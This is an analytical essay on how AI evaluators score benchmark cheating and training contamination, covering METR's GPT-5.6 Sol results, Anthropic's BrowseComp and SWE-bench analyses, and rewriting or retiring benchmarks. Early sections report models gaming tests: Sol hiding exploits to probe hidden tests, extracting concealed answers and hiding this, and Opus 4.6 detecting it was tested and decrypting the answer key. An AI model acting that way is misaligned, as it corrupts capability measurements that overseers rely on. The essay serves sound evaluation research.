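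In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model then tried to hide what it had done.

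| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not published |

The interval is so wide when flagged runs are discarded because METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. If a model cheats in two of its six attempts at a task, the evaluator still has four. But the loophole is part of the task, so a model that finds it once will probably find it again, and if it cheats in all six attempts, the results no longer include that task. METR's suite had few long tasks to begin with. METR (2026) counts 31 that take a person eight hours or more, of which METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

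Long tasks matter most because a strong model passes most of the short ones, and only its failures on long tasks show where its success rate falls to 50%. Without long tasks, METR has to extrapolate. For example, if a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 30 hours. If the model succeeds on 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the crossing moves to about 280 hours. The 11,400 hours at the top of METR's interval, more than five years of full-time work, reflects how sensitive the estimate is to results on long tasks and isn't evidence that Sol could do a five-year project.

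METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

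This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a good measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and cheating might have inflated them too. Inflation would make Sol look more capable, though, so unremarkable scores would still be evidence against a leap in ability. The trend is weaker evidence because a new model could depart from it. METR named sudden departures from the trend as a risk when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

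In that earlier assessment, METR judged that a time horizon of 20 hours was still below the level needed for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours is under 20, but the top of its interval is over 20, and the other two estimates are far higher. A horizon above 20 hours doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but METR could not have reused its earlier argument without first deciding what to do with the flagged runs.

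METR does not appear to have revised the figures since. Its policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. At the start of September 2026, its list of updates still ended in May and had no entry for Sol. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, still used a METR chart that ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Sol's absence is weak evidence that METR lacks such an estimate, because METR also skips some models for lack of time.

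### Anthropic's BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on it both as a single agent and in a multi-agent setup, where the model can delegate searches to copies of itself. In two of the multi-agent tasks, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key.

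According to The Decoder, the model in one case had processed about 30 million tokens and searched in 12 languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred that such an oddly specific question might come from a benchmark. It checked 122 questions from GAIA, a different test, before identifying BrowseComp as the source. The benchmark's creators had encrypted the answers, but the method and password were in public code, so the model wrote a program to decrypt them. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Of the two answers it decrypted, it confirmed one with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same strategy in 16 further tasks but failed for technical reasons.

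Anthropic's improved detector flagged 11 multi-agent answers as unintended solutions. Most of them probably came from simpler leaks, such as web pages that contained the answer, since the model had obtained the encrypted key in only two tasks. Anthropic blocked more sites and re-ran the 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Each question is worth 0.079 percentage points, so the drop corresponds to three lost answers. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points, to 85.94%. Anthropic made the same correction for Sonnet 4.6, which also had 11 flagged answers, but only five of those stayed correct. The table shows the published scores before and after the re-runs, and the scores the other two treatments would have produced if all 11 answers had originally counted as correct.

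| Treatment of the 11 answers | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success (original score) | 86.81% | 82.62% |
| Discard | 86.69% | 82.47% |
| Re-run (corrected score) | 86.57% | 82.07% |
| Score as failure | 85.94% | 81.75% |

Discarding the flagged runs would have given both models slightly higher scores than re-running them did, because both did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. In the re-runs, Opus 4.6 got 73% of the flagged questions right, compared with about 87% of the others, and Sonnet 4.6 got only 45% of its flagged questions right. Sonnet's corrected score of 82.07% corresponds to seven lost answers, but the re-runs account for only six, which would have left it at 82.15%. Anthropic doesn't explain the extra one.

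Even the re-run scores may be slightly too high. At least in the cases The Decoder describes, the model had tried to find the answer legitimately and failed before it looked for the key, so the re-run gave it a second chance that clean runs that failed did not get. Blocking known sites may also have left other copies of the answers accessible. Neither effect could be large. If all eight of the repeated successes were undeserved, Opus 4.6 would lose another 0.63 points, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a score near 87% on 1,266 questions.

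For the single-agent results, Anthropic instead marked unintended solutions wrong. It found three more of these in Opus 4.6's best single-agent result, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If those answers had stayed correct as often as the multi-agent ones did, about two of the three would still have counted. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine answers wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic re-checked only each model's best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its results for other configurations may still include such answers.

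The shortcut saved little effort and made the scores only slightly less accurate, but it made the two setups harder to compare. In Opus 4.6's published scores, the multi-agent setup leads by 2.8 points. If Anthropic had marked the flagged answers wrong in both setups, the lead would have been 2.2 points. An evaluator comparing two scores should treat the flagged runs in both the same way, even if the treatment is imperfect.

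Marking the answers wrong is also hard to justify as a penalty, because Anthropic had not restricted how the model searched. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not treating the behaviour as a safety failure. Re-running the flagged runs with the leaks removed avoids having to decide whether the model broke a rule.

### CAISI's rule of thumb

CAISI advises discarding runs with violations when violations are rare, and failing those runs automatically when violations affect many tasks. This is meant to keep a model from raising its score by ignoring the rules. A second language model could automatically check for violations during scoring.

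The error formula for discarding shows why this is sensible. If 1% of runs are flagged, discarding them can't move an average success rate more than one point away from the honest rate, whatever q is. If 20% are flagged, as in the example, the error could reach 12.5 points. In Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp result, only 0.87% of the answers were flagged, and discarding them would have given a score within 0.12 points of the re-run.

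METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, or 3.6% of all runs. Marking those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval from ten hours to six. A fitted curve doesn't weight every run equally, so a few runs on influential tasks can have a disproportionate effect on the result. Evaluators can judge better whether violations are rare enough to discard by checking how much the score changes when they treat those runs differently than by counting them.

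The same evaluation suggests caution about failing flagged runs automatically. Human reviewers dismissed 13 of the monitor's 27 flags because they found no real cheating. If METR had let the monitor change scores by itself, almost half of the runs it failed would have been ones the reviewers cleared. The monitor's flags needed review even though it had caught 95% of the cheating in known cases from other models.

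CAISI recommends automatic failure for cases like Sol, and METR's standard method already does something similar, with human review. Scoring the flagged runs as failures avoided the collapse that discarding them caused, because the affected tasks stayed in the data as zeros. The resulting interval is narrower but not necessarily more accurate. The 11.3-hour estimate is based on the assumption that Sol could not have done any of the flagged tasks honestly, and the interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong. CAISI's rule provides a consistent way to score a model that breaks the rules, but it doesn't establish what the model can do.

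### Safety evaluators and leaderboards

Leaderboard operators have good reasons to score cheating as failure. They need one procedure for every entrant, and they shouldn't reward a developer whose model breaks the rules. The policy may slightly underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, but that gives its developer a reason to fix the behaviour. It works only if the rules are clear in advance.

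Scoring cheating as failure is riskier for a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, because it assumes the lowest possible ability on every flagged run. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the resulting estimate for Sol as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The estimate may be accurate, but a model far more capable than Mythos could have received the same score if it had cheated on tasks it could have completed without cheating.

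The evaluator can guard against this by checking whether the safety conclusion still holds under the scoring most favorable to the model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted all the successful cheating as legitimate and removed seven tasks that seemed to have caused spurious failures. The time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR could therefore publish the stricter figure without its safety conclusion depending on it.

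Anthropic's conventions also vary with the purpose of the evaluation. It marked doubtful BrowseComp answers wrong, which lowers the headline score. In its assessment of dangerous capabilities, it used scores from every version of the model it had tested during training, and for many of those evaluations it reported the highest score.

When the conclusion depends on how flagged runs are counted, the evaluator has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose that in the example with 100 runs, an honest success rate above 65% would call for stronger safeguards. Counting the flagged runs as failures gives 50% and discarding them gives 62.5%, both below 65%, while counting them as successes gives 70%. The honest rate exceeds 65% only if the model would have passed more than 15 of the 20 flagged runs without cheating. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as imposing unnecessary safeguards,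 the evaluator should impose them whenever the chance of that is above 10%. For a leaderboard whose maintainers consider both mistakes equally bad, the chance would have to be above 50%.

The generous treatment has its own weakness, because it credits the model with a skill it may not have used. When Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp answers, it showed ability in programming and in recognising a test, but the benchmark measures web research. An evaluator concerned about hacking might learn more from those two runs than from the other 1,264, and should report them as a separate finding.

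Counting cheating as success also fails to give a useful upper bound if it raises the score beyond what the test can measure. METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so "over 270 hours" is not a meaningful upper bound on Sol's ability. The most direct way to narrow the range would have been to repair the affected long tasks and repeat every attempt at them, but METR reported no such re-run. That would have added time to an evaluation process that ordinarily takes METR at least one to two weeks.

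## Removing suspect questions or whole benchmarks, and what that costs

Repeating a run can fix a leak in the test environment, but it can't undo a model's training on a question. Evaluators who suspect training contamination therefore often remove the affected questions. If too many questions are suspect, evaluators may rewrite them or stop using the benchmark. Each of these steps can make a score more accurate, but it can also bias the score in a new direction or make it impossible to compare with earlier results.

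### How a filter changes a score

Suppose a test has 500 questions, 50 of which were in the model's training data. The model gets all 50 right and 70% of the other 450. Without the exposure, it would have solved 70% of the 50 too. Its score is 73%, three points too high.

In a benchmark of 500 questions, 50 of them contaminated, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% removes 40 contaminated questions and 45 clean ones. That leaves 415 questions, 10 of them still contaminated. The new score depends on which clean questions the detector removed.

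| The 45 clean questions removed | Correct answers left | Filtered score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ones, of which the model solved 70% | 293.5 of 415 | 70.7% | +0.7 points |
| All ones the model solved honestly | 280 of 415 | 67.5% | −2.5 points |
| All ones the model failed | 325 of 415 | 78.3% | +8.3 points |

The ten contaminated questions that the detector missed raise the score, while the loss of honest successes lowers it. If the removed questions are typical, the first effect is larger and the score stays slightly too high. The score becomes too low once 35 of the 45 are honest successes, only three or four more than the average of 31.5. An evaluator who saw the score fall from 73% to 67.5% would probably conclude that contamination had added 5.5 points, nearly double the true figure.

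Some detectors are likely to remove too many questions that the model solved without the help of contamination. A detector that compares the model's solution with the official one has this problem, because correct solutions tend to resemble each other. Methods based on the model's loss may have it too, if models do better on questions whose wording is easier for them to predict.

Removing questions also makes the score less precise. The standard error rises from about 2.0 points with 500 questions to 2.2 with 415, a small increase that is worth accepting to remove most of a three-point bias. If a stricter filter left only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, larger than the bias the filter was meant to remove.

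A weak detector can make a contaminated test look clean. The best membership inference methods in the comparison by Shi and colleagues would catch only about 16% of contaminated questions at a false positive rate of 5%. In the example, such a filter would lower the score from 73% to 72.7%. That change might reassure the evaluator, even though 42 of the 50 contaminated questions would remain.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, give a general formula for the filtered score. If c is the contaminated share of the test, and the miss rate is the share of contaminated questions that the detector fails to flag, then:

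filtered score = [(1 − c) × (1 − false positive rate) × clean accuracy + c × miss rate × contaminated accuracy] / [(1 − c) × (1 − false positive rate) + c × miss rate]

With the numbers above, the formula gives 70.7%. It assumes that the questions the detector keeps are typical of the clean and contaminated groups they came from, so it can't predict the 67.5%.

Chai and colleagues use the formula to argue that filtering fails when contamination is moderate or severe. If half of the 500 questions were contaminated, the unfiltered score would be 85%, and the same detector would lower it only to 75.5%. Their argument is weaker for mild contamination. In a model they deliberately contaminated, a filter based on Min-K% missed about 14% of the contaminated questions at a false positive rate of 10%. They also simulate a model that answers 50% of clean questions and 90% of contaminated ones correctly.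 With these figures in the formula, the filter reduces the inflation from 4 points to 0.7 when a tenth of the test is contaminated, and from 20 points to 5.4 when half of it is.

### The analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

SWE-bench problems come from public code repositories, so the official fixes can end up in a model's training data. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported signs of memorisation on the Verified, Multilingual and Pro versions of the benchmark. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, but its final patch contained the exact helper functions of the official fix.

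Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the official one and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The model looked for copied code where other approaches would have worked, and for distinctive comments that matched the official fix. Anthropic told it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged long verbatim matches in comments. Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model it compared, and marked a problem as suspect if even one attempt was flagged.

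Anthropic recalculated the scores at thresholds across the auditor's whole range. A threshold of 1.0 keeps every problem, and lower thresholds remove progressively more. Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7 removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
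| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |

At that threshold, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three. Mythos stayed well ahead at the other thresholds too, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

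The same analysis suggests some memorisation. As Anthropic returned flagged problems to the test, Mythos's pass rate stayed roughly level while the older models' rates fell. The flagged problems were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos having memorised some of the difficult ones, but a more capable model that solved them without having memorised them would produce the same pattern.

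Anthropic describes its filter as conservative against Mythos because it also removes problems that an older model may have memorised, but removing them can increase Mythos's lead. If the filter removes 20 problems that Opus 4.6 memorised and that both models solved, Mythos still leads by the same number of problems, but on a smaller test. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 13.1 points to 13.6. The advantage of the shared filter is that every model is scored on the same problems.

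### A simulated objection

*anthropic-error*, code published by the GitHub user kmdupr33, simulates a similar threshold analysis for a model whose whole lead comes from memorisation. The simulated Opus solves about 80% of 500 problems, and each problem gets a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9. The simulated Mythos has the same results, except that it also solves about half of the problems Opus failed. On those problems, its memorisation score is 0.1 to 0.65 higher than Opus's, capped at 0.9. Mythos still leads by nine or ten points at almost every threshold, even though it has no more real ability than Opus.

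However, the simulation filters each model by that model's own memorisation scores, while Anthropic applied a shared filter to all of them. Applying a shared filter to the same simulated data gives a very different result. The table shows the average leads that the code's assumptions imply.

| Threshold | Lead with separate filters | Lead with a shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
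| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.15 | 8.9 points | 0 points |

At a threshold of 0.15, the separate filter has removed all of Mythos's memorised solutions. Those were solutions to problems that Opus had failed, so the problems left for Mythos are easier than average, and it passes 89% of them. Opus is still scored on the usual mix and passes 80%. Mythos's remaining lead comes entirely from the difference between the two sets of problems, since both models would pass 89% with a shared filter.

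The simulation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's method would miss this kind of memorisation. A stronger objection is that trying every threshold tests the choice of threshold but not the auditor. If the auditor's scores had nothing to do with memorisation, every threshold would remove a random selection of problems, and the lead would stay the same however much of it came from memorisation. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report how often the auditor catches solutions that a model is known to have memorised.

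If memorisation explained Mythos's whole lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the auditor would have had to miss at least 41 of about 65 memorised solutions. Mythos solved about 65 more problems than Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark. At the 0.7 threshold, which Anthropic chose because it flags generously, at least 425 problems remained and Mythos still led by at least 9.6 points, or about 41 problems. The auditor could have missed that many if Mythos remembered the idea behind a fix but not its wording, since the auditor looked mainly for copied text.

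Besides the filtered results, Anthropic bases its conclusion on similar gains it reports on internal coding benchmarks that do not appear in any training data. This evidence would be stronger if outsiders could run those tests.

### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

Anthropic used a different method for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had removed training samples whose images matched those in the benchmark, but a text search showed that most of the question-and-answer pairs were still in the training data, so filtering out those questions would have discarded most of the benchmark.

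Instead, Anthropic's staff rewrote 100 of the questions by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, they might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new versions. Mythos, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on them, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have raised Mythos's score meaningfully.

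This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. All three models may have improved because the rewritten questions were slightly easier, which could hide some of the drop from memorised answers no longer helping. The sample is also only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for scores near Mythos's full-benchmark 86%.

Anthropic omitted a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, from the system card after finding a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data, mostly from textbooks, homework sites and document collections. Staff could have rewritten the few questions about charts and figures, but these weren't typical of the whole benchmark, so Anthropic had no good way to estimate how much the contamination had inflated scores.

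Omitting a score avoids misleading readers, but it leaves them without a comparison they would normally have. A developer could also abuse the practice by citing contamination only on benchmarks where its model did badly. Anthropic reduced that concern by naming the benchmark and explaining the omission. Publishing the score with a warning, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025, would have given readers more information, but others could then have repeated the number without the warning.

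### Filters with statistical guarantees

We cannot tell from a threshold of 0.7 how many contaminated questions are still in the test. Some researchers have proposed filters that guarantee a limit on their errors. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses conformal p-values, which compare each item's score with the scores of items whose status is known. This method, like the add-on by Zhao and colleagues, limits the expected share of false identifications among the items it flags as training data. In a benchmark filter, that means limiting the expected share of discarded questions that are clean.

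Someone reporting a score usually cares more about how many of the remaining questions are contaminated. The same mathematics can limit that share if the evaluator reverses the comparison:

1. Collect questions that the model has certainly trained on, and give each one a memorisation score.
2. For each benchmark question, count how many of these known questions have a score at least as low. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (1 + the number of known questions).
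3. Keep the benchmark questions with the smallest p-values. A standard correction for multiple testing sets the cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the kept questions are contaminated.

For example, if only one of 199 known training questions scores as low as a benchmark question, the p-value is 2/200, or 0.01. The benchmark question is a good candidate to keep because it looks cleaner than almost all the known training questions. In the 500-question example, the model's accuracy is 30 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones, so limiting contamination to 5% of the kept questions would limit the average inflation from missed contamination to 1.5 points.

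The guarantee requires the known training questions to be as strongly memorised as the contaminated benchmark questions. If the model saw the known questions 100 times and the benchmark questions only twice, the benchmark questions will look clean and the filter will keep too many of them. A developer might assemble a matching set from its own records, but outsiders rarely can. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), a survey of 50 papers, warns that all existing detection methods depend on such assumptions and shows through case studies that some of these assumptions can fail.

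A filter with a valid guarantee can still remove too many honest successes, as in the 67.5% case. The guarantee also can't make up for a weak detector. The best average AUC in Shi and colleagues' comparison was 0.68. At that AUC, even an evaluator who knew the ideal threshold would have to discard about 290 of the 500 questions to get contamination down to 5%, assuming the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width.

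Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) point out in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* that filtering separately for each model leaves the models with different tests, which makes their scores harder to compare. Suppose two equally capable models solve 90% of the easy half of a 100-question test and 50% of the hard half, so an accurate score for either is 70%. If one of them trained on 20 of the hard questions and a perfect filter removes those questions for that model alone, its expected score rises to 75%, five points above the other model's. Liu and colleagues propose using one joint filter for all of the models.

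A shared filter can remove more questions with each model added. If each model is contaminated on an independent random 10% of the test, about 59% of the questions are clean for all models when there are five, but only about 35% when there are ten. Adding an eleventh model could change the published scores of the first ten.

### Correcting the model's behaviour instead of the test

Chai and colleagues want to keep every question and suppress the model's memorised answers. Their method, DeconIEP, slightly changes the numerical representation of each question, but not its wording, before the model processes it. A small additional network learns which changes bring the model's answers closer to those of a less contaminated reference model, such as the version from before fine-tuning.

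They tested the method by fine-tuning three open models on leaked questions. The table shows accuracy on those questions after the contaminated model had been trained on each one three times.

| Model and benchmark | Never trained on the questions | Contaminated | With DeconIEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
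| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |

DeconIEP removed more than half of the inflation in all six cases, but the remaining inflation ranged from less than one point to almost 25. On a benchmark that had not leaked, it changed accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points. A stronger setting reduced the remaining inflation for Llama 3 on MMLU from 16.5 points to about three, but the change in the model's accuracy on the clean benchmark grew from about four points to ten. In a real audit, the evaluator wouldn't know how much inflation remained, so they couldn't tell which setting was right.

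The method also requires access to the model's internals and a suitable reference model, which rules out most commercial systems. If fine-tuning taught the model something useful, pulling its answers towards those of an earlier version might remove that too. The questions stay the same, but the corrected score describes an altered model that nobody will use, so scores are less comparable than the unchanged question list suggests. The method may still be useful for estimating how much contamination affected an open model's score.

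### Rewriting the questions

Rewriting contaminated questions keeps the test at its original size, but the new versions must differ enough that memorised answers don't help, while staying similar enough to measure the same thing. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 ways of rewriting questions, from adding typing errors to having a language model write related questions.

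Earlier studies often judged a rewrite by whether it brought a contaminated model's overall accuracy back to the clean level. Sun and colleagues object that the total can match by accident. Suppose a clean model gets the first and second of five questions right, and a contaminated model gets the rewritten fourth and fifth right. Both score 40%, but they agree on only one question. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question, using two measures:

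- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the rewritten version.
- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

An unchanged test has a fidelity of 1 by definition, but its resistance may be low. Replacing a mathematics test with history questions would probably give high resistance and low fidelity.

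The experiments used five benchmarks and ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues first checked that each model passed three contamination tests, then fine-tuned it on the benchmark questions. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other training examples and made one pass over the whole set. In the intensive version, they made three passes over the benchmark questions alone. The table shows some results for MMLU after intensive contamination.

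| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Reorder the answer choices | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Combine six types of change (a method called MPA) | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write new questions that require analysis of the same topic | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Small edits kept the test similar but gave little protection. The new analysis questions protected well, but a clean model's result changed on a third of them. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The four methods that wrote questions with new content were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but had low fidelity.

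Low fidelity sometimes means the rewrite has ruined the question. One TruthfulQA question asks at what age you can vote, and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. MPA added a long introduction about democracy in the United States, which made that answer wrong. An evaluator who used the rewritten question without checking would have marked a correct answer as a mistake.

But fidelity can also be low because the model changes its answers easily. Reordering the answer choices doesn't change what an MMLU question asks, yet it changed 19% of the results. A fidelity score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the questions have become harder or easier.

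Translation into Chinese seemed to succeed on one benchmark, RepliQA, which asks about fictional people and events. The translated version had a fidelity of 0.962 and raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959 under intensive contamination. However, every method had a fidelity of at least 0.957 on RepliQA, including ones that did badly elsewhere. The clean models probably got nearly every question wrong in every version, which automatically produces high fidelity. The improvement in resistance suggests the models couldn't use the memorised English answers in Chinese. On MMLU, translation raised resistance only from 0.852 to 0.855.

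These results don't contradict Anthropic's use of rewritten CharXiv questions. Its staff changed the correct answer by hand, while most of the methods in the study keep the original answer, which a contaminated model may have memorised. Anthropic also used the new versions to look for signs of memorisation and did not publish them as a replacement test. Small differences in difficulty between versions matter less when looking for memorisation, although they still limit how small an effect the comparison can detect.

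### Writing new questions

If models have memorised the old questions, new ones can replace them, but good questions are expensive to write. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000 to create, or about $270 per question. At that price, replacing the 85 questions removed in the 500-question example would cost about $23,000. More than half of that would be spent replacing clean questions that the detector flagged by mistake.

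Annual competitions give evaluators new questions for free. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Mythos Preview's training cut-off. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 97.6% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Earlier exposure to the questions is much less likely to explain this gap than it is to explain a lead on an old benchmark. The competition is weak evidence of coding ability, though, and it has only six problems. Anthropic ran each problem ten times, which reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts but doesn't make six problems representative of mathematics. Next year's problems may also be harder, so a change in scores might not reflect a change in the models.

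### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier coding ability. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

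OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model scoring 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so faulty tests could account for most of its failures.

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test accepts only one implementation, a model that remembers the official fix will pass, but a model that writes a different correct fix will fail. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it failed only about 30 problems, so it passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. Progress at the top of the scale therefore now depends heavily on problems where memorisation would be a particular advantage. The score doesn't prove memorisation, because a faulty test may still accept many solutions that weren't memorised.

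Evaluators could remove the 82 problems and keep the other 418, but this would bias the benchmark in the models' favour. OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, so its audit was good at finding tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, so most of them would be among the problems OpenAI did not examine. If the model that scored 80.9% failed all 82 faulty problems, its score on the remaining problems would be about 97%. To correct the benchmark fairly, auditors would also need to check a sample of the problems that models pass.

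The replacement may not stay clean for long either. Anthropic's system card describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", but also reports signs of memorisation on it. SWE-bench Pro takes its problems from public repositories, so new training data can continue to include the fixes.

### Repairing a benchmark

Correcting faulty tasks avoids discarding the whole benchmark but still changes what a score means. Anthropic tested Mythos on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its original form, and again with fixes from the forthcoming version 2.1 and time limits raised to four hours, about four times the original.

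| Model | Original tasks and limits | Corrected tasks and longer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 82% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's Codex software | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Mythos's lead grew from about 14 points to 17. The higher scores may measure coding ability better, since a slow connection to the model now causes fewer failures. But Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed, and neither new score is comparable with older ones.

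### Comparability over time

Retiring a benchmark is especially disruptive for people who track progress over several years. The simplest way to connect an old benchmark to a new one is to run both on the same models. Anthropic's system card includes results on both an old and a new benchmark for three models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
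| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 points |

No fixed adjustment converts one score into the other. Subtracting 27 points would work for Opus and Gemini but would underestimate Mythos by 11 points. A curve fitted to many models might do better, but contamination of the old benchmark would distort it. Evaluators also can't add older models once their developers have withdrawn them.

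Keeping a benchmark's name does not guarantee that its scores stay comparable over time either. Epoch AI runs *SWE-bench Verified* on the 484 problems that work on its infrastructure, and it significantly upgraded the software around the models in February 2026. A jump in scores at that point could come from the new software, even if the questions and models stayed the same. Re-running a few older models with the new software would show how much of the jump came from the upgrade.

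The value of comparability depends on the decision. A company choosing between current coding models has little use for scores from 2024, so it can run all the candidates on a newer test. A researcher studying the pace of progress may prefer a flawed test with a long record, as long as the flaws affect each generation of models similarly. But contamination usually affects newer models more, because the answers have had more time to enter their training data. Epoch AI has kept its SWE-bench Verified page online with the label "Flawed", so researchers can still use the old results, but anyone who copies a score from the page has to include the label.

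## Using scores that someone else reported

People who compare AI models usually take some of their scores from developers' announcements or public leaderboards, because they can't afford to run every test themselves. These scores can mislead even if the test is sound and the developer calculated the score correctly, because the developer may have run the test in several ways and published only the most flattering result.

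### Favourable settings and undisclosed links

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's public games. The model scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations, and the score rose to 38.3%.

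OpenAI recommends the second setup because its own products work that way, which is a good reason to publish the higher score. But anyone who compared that score with another company's score from ARC Prize's harness would partly be comparing harnesses. Reiter (2025) describes an earlier case, in which Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says that OpenAI could perhaps justify how it had adjusted the test, but that the adjustment made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

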